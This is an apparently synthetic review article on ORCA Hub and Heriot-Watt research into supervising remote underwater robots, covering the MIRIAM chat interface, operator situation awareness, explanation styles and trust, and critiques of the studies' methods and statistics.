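# ORCA Hub research on human–robot interaction, explanation and trust

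## The ORCA Hub and the problem of trusting a robot out of sight

The ORCA Hub was a British research consortium that developed robots for inspecting and maintaining offshore energy sites, such as oil and gas platforms and wind farms. Its full name was the UK Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Hub for Offshore Energy Asset Integrity Management. Two Scottish universities, Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh, led it through their joint Edinburgh Centre for Robotics. The other members were Imperial College London, Oxford University and Liverpool University, according to Julian Turner's offshore-industry article *A question of trust*. The Hub aimed to get people out of dangerous places. In *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams*, a position paper from the Hub, Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) envisaged teams of robots that would inspect and service installations with a good deal of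 independence while human supervisors stayed at a distance.

Supervising a robot from a distance is harder because the supervisor can't see it. Helen Hastie, a professor of computer science at Heriot-Watt who led one of the Hub's work packages, studied this problem with her group. Their best-known product is MIRIAM, a chat interface that lets a person ask a robot system in ordinary English what it is doing and why. They also ran experiments on how well people follow a remote mission, how much an explanation should contain, and how a robot's failures affect trust.

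Much of the early work concerned autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), uncrewed submersibles that carry out a mission without continuous human control. The operator is the person who plans and monitors the mission, usually from a distance, and is responsible for it. SeeByte, a company spun out of Heriot-Watt in 2001, supplied the software that ran the vehicles, and its staff co-wrote many of the papers.

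### Before and after the Hub

This research began before the Hub and always had other sponsors. The MIRIAM project's *Related Publications* go back to 2015, when Hastie wrote about military uses for software that turns data into text and, with a colleague, demonstrated a prototype that wrote a debrief after an AUV mission. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, funded a reporting system of this kind, REGIME, and then MIRIAM itself. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017), which presented the chat interface, acknowledges Dstl and Hastie's fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Leverhulme Trust, but does not mention the Hub.

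The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded the Hub through grant EP/R026173/1, which the group's papers date to 2017–2021. The grant appears in their acknowledgements from 2018, often alongside defence funding. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges Dstl, the EPSRC and the fellowship, and the main test of MIRIAM with expert operators had the same three sources of support.

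Two further grants overlap with the later work, and *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) lists both alongside the Hub's. One funded HUME (Human-Machine Teaming for Maritime Environments), which the project describes as a partnership between Heriot-Watt and SeeByte for earlier-stage research than they had usually done together. The other funded the Node in Trust, a £3.8 million project within a national programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. Hastie led the Node, with academic partners at Imperial and the University of Manchester. According to Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* page, its subject is how to establish, maintain and repair trust.

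Several sponsors funded this long line of research, so it would be unfair to credit the Hub with all of it. Its defence origins are still visible in places. For example, one standard task for SeeByte's vehicles is to return to a suspected unexploded mine and re-examine it.

### One mission, seen from the shore

The operator knows a good deal about a mission before it starts. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes the planning process. The operator enters a set of objectives, such as surveying an area of seabed in a search pattern. Neptune, SeeByte's software for letting vehicles plan and act autonomously, calculates a provisional route for each vehicle. SeeTrack, SeeByte's map-and-table control display, draws the routes on a chart. The operator accepts the plan or moves objectives between vehicles, then uploads the final version and starts the mission.

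After that, information becomes scarce. Radio barely travels through seawater, so a submerged vehicle has to communicate by sound. In *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues reported that the acoustic modems they used in a Scottish sea loch had a maximum range of 3,500 metres and could send at most 13.9 kilobits per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph would take nearly ten minutes to arrive, with nothing lost on the way. Their vehicle could run for 8 to 14 hours at 2.5 knots, but if it headed straight out at that speed, it would leave modem range in about 45 minutes. A surface vessel can relay the signal further, but the underwater part of the link stays slow and unreliable.

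Meanwhile the plan may change because currents shift or because a sensor picks up something of interest, which the system adds as a new objective. A vehicle working on one objective can also declare a temporary exclusion zone around it. Any vehicle may then leave the provisional plan and take up a different objective. The software is designed to allow this because nobody on shore could steer a vehicle over such a link. A vehicle off its expected route may therefore be working correctly.

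The operator has to judge all this with very little information. Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020), in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, observed that a remote robot is typically "a moving dot on a screen". Someone standing next to a robot can see that it has a camera or that a wheel has jammed, but an operator can't tell either from a dot.

GPS does not work underwater, so an AUV estimates its position from its own instruments and surfaces from time to time to correct the estimate. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a vehicle begins to spiral towards the surface, and MIRIAM offers two innocent reasons. The vehicle may be taking a GPS fix before a survey, to improve the quality of the data, or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. MIRIAM assigns only medium confidence to each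 reason until more data arrive.

Both of those reasons are routine. An operator who gets no explanation also has to consider a fault, and faults and failing batteries are common enough concerns that MIRIAM has alerts for them. Mistaking a GPS fix for a fault can lead the operator to end a healthy mission needlessly, and the opposite mistake leaves a damaged and expensive vehicle running. Robb and colleagues wanted better communication partly to avoid "unnecessary costly aborts", and Hastie and colleagues had already presented fewer aborts as a benefit of MIRIAM, but neither paper includes a count of them. It is believable that operators abort healthy missions, given that SeeByte staff were among the writers, but how often they do it and what it costs remain open questions.

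The Ministry of Defence was still funding work on the same problem after the end date of the Hub's grant. In August 2022, *SeeByte Selected to Develop Future Crewed-uncrewed Teaming Concept*, in Marine Technology News, reported that the Ministry had made an award to SeeByte for software that would predict a vehicle's actions between updates and show the operator any departure from the prediction.

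### What the operator needs to understand

Four terms recur throughout this research, and they are easy to run together.

**Situation awareness** means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Robb and colleagues adopted this three-level definition from Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist. For an AUV, perception covers facts such as the vehicle's location and current objective. Comprehension means understanding what those facts imply, for instance that the survey is running late. Projection means predicting what comes next, such as whether the battery will last as far as the recovery point.

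A poor link damages all three. If the last message is several minutes old, even the vehicle's present position is a projection. Robb and colleagues noted in passing that autonomy adds another strain, because operators take less part in the task as the machine does more of it but remain accountable for the outcome.

A **mental model** is a person's internal picture of a robot. Following the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, the group distinguished functional models, which concern what the robot is doing, from structural models, which concern how it works. An operator who knows that the vehicle is coming up for a GPS fix has a good functional model of that moment, and one who also knows the rules behind such fixes has a better structural model. In a sample exchange in *Explain Yourself*, the user asks why the vehicle has not taken a fix for some time, and the system replies that the vehicle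 may not take one on that leg of the journey. Knowing what the vehicle is doing answers only the immediate question, but knowing how it works should also help the next time something similar happens, including when the link is down and the operator cannot ask the system.

Situation awareness and mental models support each other, but a person can have one without the other. A skilled engineer can understand very well how an AUV works without knowing where it is at the moment, and a newcomer can read its correct depth off a table without knowing why the depth is changing. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues were particularly worried about the newcomer, because operators are often not the people who designed the robot. They drew on the design theorist Donald Norman's point that a designer never explains the system to the user in person, so the user has to work it out from the system itself and may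 well get it wrong.

**Transparency** is the degree to which a person can find out what a system is doing and why. It is a property of the system, whereas situation awareness and mental models belong to the person. A highly transparent system can still confuse its operator if its answers are too long or come at a bad moment. The MIRIAM project's *About MIRIAM* page lists more transparency and less information overload among its objectives, but a designer cannot always achieve both.

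### Trust that fits the robot

The fourth term is **appropriate trust**, which is trust that matches what the robot can do. The group was using the idea by 2017, when Hastie, Liu and Patron wrote in *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces* that autonomous systems must instil "the appropriate level of trust" if operators and society are to accept them. The paper also reported a relationship between trust in an AUV and the clarity of the user's mental model.

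Appropriate trust can mean less trust as well as more. Operators who trust a sound vehicle too little will abort good missions or do by hand what the vehicle does better, and the people the robots were meant to bring ashore may stay offshore. Operators who trust a vehicle too much stop checking it or send it on jobs it cannot do, and the resulting harm comes later and is less visible. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues named misuse and over-trust among the problems that transparency should prevent.

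A good explanation will therefore sometimes lower trust. If a vehicle is surfacing because its battery is failing, an operator who learns this should rely on it less. But Robb and colleagues found in 2023 that one style of explanation made people more confident in their diagnosis of a robot's failure without making the diagnosis more accurate.

A questionnaire can show that trust went up, but not that the rise was justified, unless the researchers also compare it with how well the robot performs, or at least with how well the participants understood it. In the same papers, the group calls for appropriate trust but also writes of instilling trust and increasing adoption, as if the robots could be relied on and only the users needed persuading. That may often be true of a mature commercial AUV, but it is still an assumption, and one that suits companies selling robots.

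### Near robots and distant ones

ORCA Hub researchers repeatedly justify their work with an earlier finding that people trust remote robots less than robots in the same room. They usually cite *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2008), which describes an experiment at Yale University. Participants did simple book-moving tasks with a humanoid robot that was either physically present or shown on a video display. They readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but when it was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual instruction from it and gave it more personal space.

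Broader evidence points the same way. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works and concluded that robots were more persuasive, and made a better impression, when they shared a space with the user than when they appeared on a screen. People also performed better with them. Once both were on a screen, a real robot and a virtual character drew much the same response, so what counted was presence and not the possession of a body. (The 2023 paper by Robb and colleagues cites a different Li at this point, for an article about a robot that inspects steam generators in nuclear plants. It looks like a slip for this survey.)

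The effect could plausibly run in the same direction for an AUV, but the Yale experiment differed from a control room in several ways. Its remote robot was a humanoid on video, which gives people far more to look at than a dot on a chart. Its tasks were social, and no link dropped out. Most importantly, trust in the experiment meant doing what the robot asked, whereas an AUV operator gives the orders and trusts the vehicle by leaving it alone to carry them out. Hastie and colleagues went beyond what the experiment tested when they cited it for the claim that trust is harder to establish where communication is intermittent.

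The extra trust that people give to a nearby robot is not always good either. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) summarises studies in which people were more willing to obey a physically present robot even when its commands were irrational. Those people trusted the robot too much by the standard of appropriate trust. The lower trust that people place in a distant robot might therefore be a fault to correct in some cases and sensible caution in others, and comparing it with trust in a nearby robot does not show which.

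Some interviews in the more recent *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) come closer to the operator's position. Participants worked alongside robots and could call one over to help read QR codes. Nearness mattered again, with 14 of the 22 participants naming it as the critical factor in which robot they called. The robots also lost communication for a time. Some participants felt able to trust them again once the robots answered a call, but not as fully as at the start. One described this as "half trust", because the robot had shown that it could cut out for a long period. A few interviews are weak evidence of how common this reaction is. Still, the participant was cautious because of a real limitation of the robot, and a better explanation should not have removed that caution.

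## The MIRIAM chat interface and its test with expert operators

MIRIAM (Multimodal Intelligent inteRactIon for Autonomous systeMs) places a chat window beside SeeTrack's map and tables. "Multimodal" refers to this pairing of text with graphics. An operator can follow a vehicle's track on the chart while typing questions about its battery, its current objective or how much of a survey it has finished. In 2018 the group tested the combination on 16 people who knew SeeTrack well. That study is the main evidence that chat helps operators keep track of a mission, and the group's later work relies on it.

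### One question through the system

An operator might ask "What is the battery level of vehicle0?" and then "What about vehicle1?". The second question can't be answered from its words alone because it doesn't mention a battery. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb and colleagues describe the components that handle follow-up questions like this.

MIRIAM repeatedly requests information from Neptune through an application programming interface, which lets one program get data from another. It stores the vehicles' status and the mission plan in a database, so the latest battery reading for vehicle1 is already there when the operator asks for it.

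A parser converts the operator's typed question into a formal request that does not depend on the operator's phrasing. If a question is incomplete, the parser's rules fill the gap from the previous one, so "What about vehicle1?" after a question about battery level becomes a request for the battery level of vehicle1. The parser can handle vehicle names from the mission plan, so nobody has to program them in advance. It can also link a pronoun to an earlier question, as when "What is its estimated time to completion?" follows "Where is Vehicle0?".

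An interaction manager then uses further rules to choose the kind of reply. Sometimes it asks the operator to clarify, but here it has all the information it needs, so it takes the figure from the database. The figure then goes into a template, a stock sentence with a gap, to produce "The battery level is 62 percent". The reply doesn't include the reading's age, and the present tense makes it easy to forget that the link may be slow.

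The first version, a 2017 prototype demonstrated by Hastie and colleagues, was simpler. It combined a custom parser with AIML, a markup language for pattern-matching chatbots, and used a single component to retrieve the data and compose the reply. Both versions kept the chat software separate from the vehicle. The designers of WITAS, an earlier conversational system for aircraft, had built the vehicle's plan into the dialogue software, which tied the software to that one system. MIRIAM connects to vehicles through Neptune, so it can work with any vehicle that runs Neptune, whether in the air, on the surface or underwater.

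### Alerts, reminders and the case for rules

Operators can't ask about a problem they don't know exists, so MIRIAM also sends messages unprompted, such as when a vehicle reaches its survey area or its battery drops below 50%. Critical alerts stay pinned to the window while the rest of the conversation scrolls. Operators can also set reminders in the chat. In one sample exchange, MIRIAM reports a low battery, the user asks for a reminder to ask maintenance to check it, and MIRIAM confirms the reminder.

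MIRIAM does all of this with rules and templates, and none of its language comes from a model trained on examples. Robb and colleagues explain that the funders required regularised expressions that conformed with standard operating procedures. This suits defence work, where an operator should be able to rely on the same event always producing the same words. Templates also prevent the system from making up information such as a battery reading. The drawback is that it accepts only a narrow range of questions. One participant in the 2018 study complained that "it can be hard to think of a different way to phrase a question". The researchers suggested that a later hybrid might use machine learning to handle more varied situations while still following the rules.

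Large language models have since made the narrow range much easier to fix, but the worry about invented answers remains. Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, argue from their experience of sea trials at a NATO research centre that such models suit status queries and fault diagnosis, provided that structured vehicle data constrain them. They would not yet give the models direct control of a vehicle. Their position paper reports no experiment, but a small test at Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh supports the point about structured data. Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, asked three open models whether a simulated vehicle could carry out a two-part mission when it lacked the manipulator for the second part. The best model was right in all five runs with a formal list of the mission's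 requirements, but in only two of five without it. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so stronger ones might need less help. MIRIAM's database similarly tied each answer to a record of the mission.

### Sixteen experts and eight questions

For the 2018 study, Robb and colleagues recruited 16 volunteers, 14 men and two women aged 25 to 40, who all worked on developing SeeTrack at the company that makes it. The researchers avoided novices, who would probably have favoured chat just because it was easier to learn than the map and tables. Because experts are scarce, the researchers did not divide them into groups. Instead, they gave everyone the same task and looked for correlations.

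The paper calls the participants "expert operators", which is slightly generous because they were engineers who had built the display and may not have run missions as their job. They also worked for the same company as two of the paper's writers, which could have raised their ratings.

Each participant watched a recording of a simulated AUV mission in SeeTrack, with a working chat window alongside. The researchers ran the mission at eight times normal speed to make it harder to follow and to save the volunteers' time. At set points the experimenter paused it and asked a question aloud. The eight questions covered Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, from perceiving the vehicle's status to projecting whether its battery would last to the recovery point. "Don't know" counted as wrong. After each answer, participants said whether it came from chat, from SeeTrack or from both.

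Mean accuracy was 85.2%, or 109 correct answers out of 128. Every participant answered at least five of the eight questions correctly. Participants named the chat as a source for a median of six answers and SeeTrack for a median of four, with "both" counted towards each. The difference was statistically significant and surprised the researchers, because the participants had helped to build SeeTrack.

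The participants had also filled in a questionnaire on cognitive style, including how far they preferred to think in diagrams and spatial relations. Those with a stronger spatial preference used chat less and gave fewer correct answers. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two measures are related after removing the influence of a third, in this case spatial preference. Accuracy then correlated with chat use at 0.72 and with SeeTrack use at -0.58, on a scale from -1 (a perfect negative relationship) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect positive one).

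MIRIAM answered 86.4% of queries appropriately, excluding misspelled queries and those outside its scope. The figure falls to 84.0% when misspelled queries are included, and to 78.8% when out-of-scope queries are included as well. For one participant, the figure for all queries was only 58%. The all-queries figure is the most useful guide to practice, because real operators make typing errors and can't know in advance where the software's scope ends.

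The participants' opinions were favourable but mixed. The mean score on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, was 75.6 in the paper's table and 76.6 in its text, a difference too small to matter. Participants rated SeeTrack and MIRIAM together, and the researchers collected no score for SeeTrack alone, so the result cannot show whether chat made the system more usable. Median satisfaction with the chat component alone was 3 out of 5.

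The written comments help explain that middling score. Eight people praised how easily or quickly they could extract information, and one valued chat as a way to confirm what SeeTrack was showing. Others found MIRIAM's knowledge shallow. One participant asked what a "general electric fault" was, and MIRIAM could report the fault but not explain it. Five people liked the notifications, while two thought there was sometimes too much information. One of those two suspected the accelerated mission was the cause.

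### Whether chat improved awareness

Nobody in the study used graphics alone, so it can't show whether a conversational agent improves situation awareness "over a system that uses graphics alone", though Robb and colleagues list evidence of this among their contributions. The same 16 people might have scored 65% or 95% with SeeTrack by itself. The correlation doesn't settle the question either, because more attentive participants might have both explored the new tool more and answered better anyway.

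The questions may also have favoured chat. "What is the total mission progress?" is close to a query that MIRIAM was built to answer, and the participants had just read a sheet explaining what they could ask it. Being able to get the answer right by typing the question in would be a real advantage, but a narrower one than understanding the mission better.

The negative correlation for SeeTrack isn't separate evidence either. If every answer came from chat, SeeTrack or both, a person's SeeTrack count is eight minus the number of answers that came from chat alone, so the correlations of 0.72 and -0.58 partly describe the same pattern. With only 16 people, a rough 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, and accuracy scores ranged only from five to eight correct answers. But the adjustment for spatial style doesn't seem to have created the result, since the published coefficients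 imply an unadjusted correlation of about 0.8.

It is also unclear what the accuracy score measures. The researchers modelled their pauses on Endsley's freeze technique. In a study of air traffic controllers, *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) compared the standard version of that technique, SAGAT, with an alternative called SPAM. SAGAT hides the displays before asking a question, so the person has to answer from memory. SPAM leaves the displays in view and mainly measures how fast the person answers.

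Robb and colleagues do not mention hiding the displays, and several details suggest that the displays stayed available. Participants named a source for each answer, the analysis included their response times, and the conclusion refers to people "asked to extract information" from the interface. If the displays stayed available, the procedure combined SAGAT's pauses and accuracy score with SPAM's open displays, and the score partly measures how well participants could look up answers.

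Looking things up is relevant to awareness. Durso and colleagues point out that a controller need not memorise an aircraft's call sign but should know where to find it. When the answers are on screen, though, speed is a more informative measure than accuracy, and the 2018 paper uses time to answer only to help explain user satisfaction. The study suggests that people who relied on chat found mission facts more accurately. It probably didn't test whether they also had a better mental picture of the mission to rely on if the link failed.

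Adding all eight questions into one score also hides differences between levels of awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 systematic reviews of such methods. One of those reviews found that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, which included analysing the results by level or by question. The distinction between levels can matter a good deal. In the air traffic study, which had only 12 participants, controllers who were better at questions about the present tended to leave more work unfinished, while those who were more aware of the future tended to perform better. The AUV study's pooled score can't show whether heavy chat users were better at predicting how long the battery would last or just at reading its current charge.

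The simulation also differed from an actual mission in ways that could have helped or hindered chat. It ran at eight times normal speed, which may have made a written log unusually valuable because the map changed so quickly, but messages also piled up faster. The chat database held every event and status update from the simulated mission, so the participants never faced the missing messages that make remote supervision hard. The researchers also cautioned that the participants may have used chat so much because it was new, and that only long-term studies could check this.

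A better comparison would not need many more people. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had each of 20 participants use both a chat agent and a dashboard to answer questions about a simulated factory, varying which came first. Participants said chat took less effort for getting a direct answer, while the dashboard gave them an overview and a way to check. Most were computer science students, so the results may not transfer to AUV experts. But the same design, with SeeTrack alone in one session and SeeTrack plus MIRIAM in the other, would have tested the 2018 claim directly.

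### From the simulator to the sea

In their paper on relaying acoustic messages, published later in 2018, Robb and colleagues overstated the evidence when they wrote that adding MIRIAM had "already been shown to improve situation awareness" for experienced operators. Elsewhere in the paper they said, more accurately, that its use was associated with improved awareness.

That paper's own contribution was to connect MIRIAM to a real vehicle for the first time. An AUV surveyed a small area of seabed in a Scottish sea loch, while the operator sat in a control room on shore with no acoustic modem. A small uncrewed surface vehicle relayed messages in both directions. It received the AUV's acoustic messages through a modem hanging below its hull, repackaged them and sent them by WiFi to a boosted antenna on land. The command to start the mission reached the AUV by the same route in reverse.

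After six days of trials spread over about six weeks, an operator could watch the mission in SeeTrack and question MIRIAM about it live. The trials also exposed faults that had not appeared in simulation. Simulated vehicles were always reachable over WiFi, so MIRIAM's code for finding vehicles wasn't ready for one with an intermittent acoustic link. The real AUV also formatted its messages differently. MIRIAM still relayed the plan and objectives correctly, but the difference affected the vehicle's GPS location data, which is a serious weakness in a tool for following a vehicle out of sight. MIRIAM could only answer questions at this stage, and commands still went through SeeTrack. The team called the trials a success, and the engineering did succeed, but the trials did not measure the operator's awareness or trust.

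In October 2018 Hastie and colleagues demonstrated a version of MIRIAM that could also explain a vehicle's behaviour. In 2019 Heriot-Watt researchers published an in-depth qualitative study in which twelve marine research scientists and engineers tried out a prototype conversational agent. The researchers examined the content and style of the agent's language and made nine design recommendations for future agents. Detailed sessions like these are a good way to discover needs that designers have missed, but they can't establish that an agent built to the recommendations would leave operators better informed.

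The group also considered chat for planning missions. *Corpus of Multimodal Interaction for Collaborative Planning* (Katsakioris, Laskov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Wizard of Oz study of a simulated assistant called VERSO, in which one hidden person typed the replies and another drew the plans in SeeTrack. Across 22 dialogues with SeeTrack users, around 16% of dialogue acts were exchanges about pictures of the plan, and participants rated the pictures 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness. Chat therefore seems a poor substitute for a chart when the task is spatial.

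In his trade press interview with Hastie, Turner said that the first MIRIAM prototype had gone on to trials with real AUVs at Loch Linnhe, on the west coast of Scotland, "successfully increasing situational awareness and trust". He gave no measurements. These may be the same trials as in the relay paper, whose acknowledgements include an underwater centre at Fort William, a town on that loch. But Turner mentioned reports on subsea pipelines, and the paper describes only a simple seabed survey. If they were the same trials, the paper contains nothing to support his claim about awareness and trust.

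Turner also described a collaboration with the French oil and gas company Total, which took MIRIAM from AUVs to robots on energy installations. Operators would speak or type to a digital twin, a virtual replica of the site and its equipment. The replica has to help MIRIAM work out which valve or gauge an operator means among many thousands of items, which is much harder than telling vehicle0 from vehicle1. Hastie said that MIRIAM now also accepted commands, such as a request for a robot to send back an inspection image. The first planned use was with a tracked robot on routine inspections at Total's Shetland Gas Plant. The system had not yet started work there when Turner wrote, so the benefits he listed, including lower costs and fewer people in hazardous places, were still aims.

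## How much an explanation should say

MIRIAM could look up a battery level in its database, but no status message contained the reason a vehicle had started to spiral towards the surface. In 2018, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues published a method for turning an expert's knowledge of such reasons into explanations. They also tested how many reasons an explanation should give and how much detail each one needs. The results favoured several brief reasons, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

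### From an expert's commentary to an answer

The researchers used what they call the "speak-aloud" method, in which an expert watched recorded missions in SeeTrack and explained out loud why the vehicles behaved as they did. They then arranged the commentary as a decision tree, in which a behaviour, such as spiralling up, branches into its possible reasons, and the reasons branch into finer detail.

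When an operator asks a "why" question, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's current status and history to find the reasons that could apply. It calculates a confidence value for each reason and shows the operator a label: high for above 80%, medium for 40% to 80% and low for below 40%. The researchers set these bands in consultation with the expert. MIRIAM then uses templates to put the result into words.

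Phrases such as "it is likely" could have replaced the labels, but in *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues reported informal feedback from users that such phrases might reduce confidence in the system. Lower confidence may be appropriate when a message is uncertain. Neither paper reports checking whether reasons labelled "high confidence" are right at least 80% of the time, so an operator cannot know how far to rely on the label.

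MIRIAM also answers "why not" questions, like the earlier one about a missing GPS fix, by giving the rule that constrains the vehicle. Here the group drew on a 2009 study by Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues summarise it as finding that both kinds of explanation increased understanding, but only "why" explanations increased trust.

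The speak-aloud method works with any kind of autonomy, from hand-written rules to a neural network, because the expert needs to see only what the vehicle does. But the tree records the expert's account of the behaviour, which may not match the software's actual reasoning. An expert who knows Neptune's rules well will probably be right most of the time. With a neural network, the expert would have to guess at reasons that nobody can read from the software, and MIRIAM would present the guesses in the same confident format. Even when MIRIAM gives "all the reasons", it can give only those in the tree. If the expert never mentioned a particular fault, MIRIAM would explain the behaviour of a vehicle with that fault by listing the harmless reasons in the tree.

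Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expected the explanations to suit operators because the expert came from the same group of users. That should make the wording familiar, but an expert who shares the operators' misconceptions will not correct them.

### One question in three styles

The experiment varied two properties of an explanation, soundness and completeness. For Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, soundness meant how much detail each reason gave, and completeness meant how many of the possible reasons the explanation included. Take the earlier example, in which an operator asks "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" and two reasons fit the data. The three styles give these answers:

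- **Several detailed reasons** (high soundness, high completeness): the vehicle may be taking a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the quality of the data, or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. Both have medium confidence.
- **One detailed reason** (high soundness, low completeness): the vehicle is taking a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the quality of the data, with medium confidence.
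- **Several brief reasons** (low soundness, high completeness): the vehicle may be taking a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth. Both have medium confidence, and the answer leaves out the purpose of the fix and the depth in metres.

The operator asks again once the vehicle reaches the survey area. All three styles now confirm the GPS fix with high confidence, and the two detailed ones repeat its purpose.

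The one-reason style gives the reason with the highest confidence and breaks ties in an order that the expert recommended. This is riskier than it looks in the example, because if later data favour the safe depth, an operator who was told only about the GPS fix will see MIRIAM contradict itself. An operator who was given both reasons will instead see it narrow the list. The researchers wanted to test this and say that one of their videos contains such a reversal, but the sample dialogue they print for the same question does not.

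They did not test a single brief reason because they thought it would leave out too much to be useful.

### Twenty-one specialists and three videos

The participants were 21 AUV specialists from industry and academia, 18 men and three women, including operators and software engineers. Seven saw each style. They took part online and watched three videos of a mission in SeeTrack with a chat alongside, so they read another user's questions instead of asking their own. In the first two videos, the user asked why the vehicle was spiralling down and then up. In the third, the user asked why it was not doing one of its targets.

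After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the explanations had increased their understanding of how AUVs work and of what the vehicles were doing. The average of the two ratings is the study's general score for the participant's mental model. Participants also rated whether the explanations would be worth reading, and after the last video they completed a trust questionnaire.

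| Style | General understanding | How AUVs work | What they were doing | Worth reading | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.86 | 5.57 | 6.14 | 6.24 | 72.0% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.31 | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 76.7% |
| One detailed reason | 5.00 | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.62 | 68.4% |

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues reported that explanations giving several brief reasons scored significantly higher than the other two styles on all three measures of understanding. The styles did not differ significantly on trust, satisfaction or whether the explanations were worth reading. The researchers suggest that the one-reason group had the lowest mean trust because the system seemed to change its mind, but the trust scores are too erratic to need an explanation, since the group given several brief reasons had the lowest median.

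The researchers' comparisons support brevity more strongly than completeness, which they concluded was the consistent factor in understanding. Of the two styles that gave several reasons, which differed only in detail, the brief one led to significantly better understanding. The two detailed styles differed only in the number of reasons, and the difference in understanding between them fell just short of significance (p = 0.02, where the researchers required p < 0.0167).

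The third video, which the researchers designed to compare simple explanations with detailed ones, also gives some reason to doubt that experts generally want less detail. By the end of it, the group given one detailed reason had the highest average for understanding how AUVs work. But everyone saw the videos in the same order, so this may reflect practice, the kind of question or chance among seven people.

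### Why experts might need less

The terms soundness and completeness came from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which studied a system that recommended songs. The 17 participants had no background in computer science. Each listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

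The most detailed and complete explanations did best, contrary to the researchers' expectations. People who received them got three of the top four scores, while those who received sound but incomplete explanations were among the worst. The groups had only four or five people each, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. Their specialists already knew a lot about AUVs, so extra detail may have been redundant or frustrating, and people put effort into an explanation only if they expect to benefit from it. This is plausible, since an engineer who reads "GPS fix" doesn't need to be told that a fix improves survey data. But the experiment included no novices, so it could not test whether expertise made the difference.

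A simpler possibility is that the two studies varied different things. Kulesza and colleagues defined soundness as how truthfully each part of an explanation described the system. Their recommender combined 100 decision trees, but the least sound version of the explanations attributed each choice to a single feature of the song, such as its loudness. This misdescribed the system, and one participant complained that it kept going back to loudness. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the group that received this version. In the AUV study, "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" leaves something out but is just as true as the longer version. The AUV result is therefore not evidence that experts tolerate false simplifications. By Kulesza and colleagues' definition, even a long answer from the speak-aloud tree could be unsound if the expert had misread the software.

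The studies agree more about giving several reasons. Kulesza and colleagues advised that if users find full explanations too much effort, designers should cut soundness before completeness, which is close to the style that did best with AUV specialists. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs of explanation. Participants rated a richer design as more complete than another, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The same design also scored higher on sufficient detail and two aspects of trust, but those differences were not significant after correction.

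There is less evidence for including confidence labels. Only two people in the song study mentioned the system's certainty, once each, and Kulesza and colleagues found no evidence that information about certainty helped understanding. All three explanation styles in the AUV experiment included the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether they helped.

### A statistic that is too large

The 2018 ratings measure whether participants felt they had learned something. A specialist could give the explanations a 6 and still misunderstand the vehicle, and nobody asked participants to predict what it would do next. Participants also rated their own knowledge highly before the study began, averaging 6.2 out of 7 for understanding how AUVs work and 6.3 for what AUVs can do. Those questions were about AUVs in general, so the scores can't be compared with the later ratings. No group watched the videos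 without explanations, so the study can't show that explanations improved understanding, only that people rated some styles above others.

The significance of even that difference is doubtful. The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which puts all the scores in order and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. With 21 people in three equal groups and no tied scores, the statistic is largest when one group takes ranks 1 to 7, the next 8 to 14 and the last 15 to 21. The average ranks are then 4, 11 and 18, against an overall average of 11, and the statistic is

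12 ÷ (21 × 22) × 7 × (7² + 0² + 7²) = 17.82.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues reported 17.846 for the general understanding score. Tied scores can raise the limit to at most 20, but even then about 89% of the variation in ranks would have to lie between the groups. Almost everyone given several brief reasons would have had to score above almost everyone given several detailed ones, and likewise for each lower group. The published averages differ by at most 0.86, with standard deviations of about 1 to 1.3, so the groups clearly overlapped.

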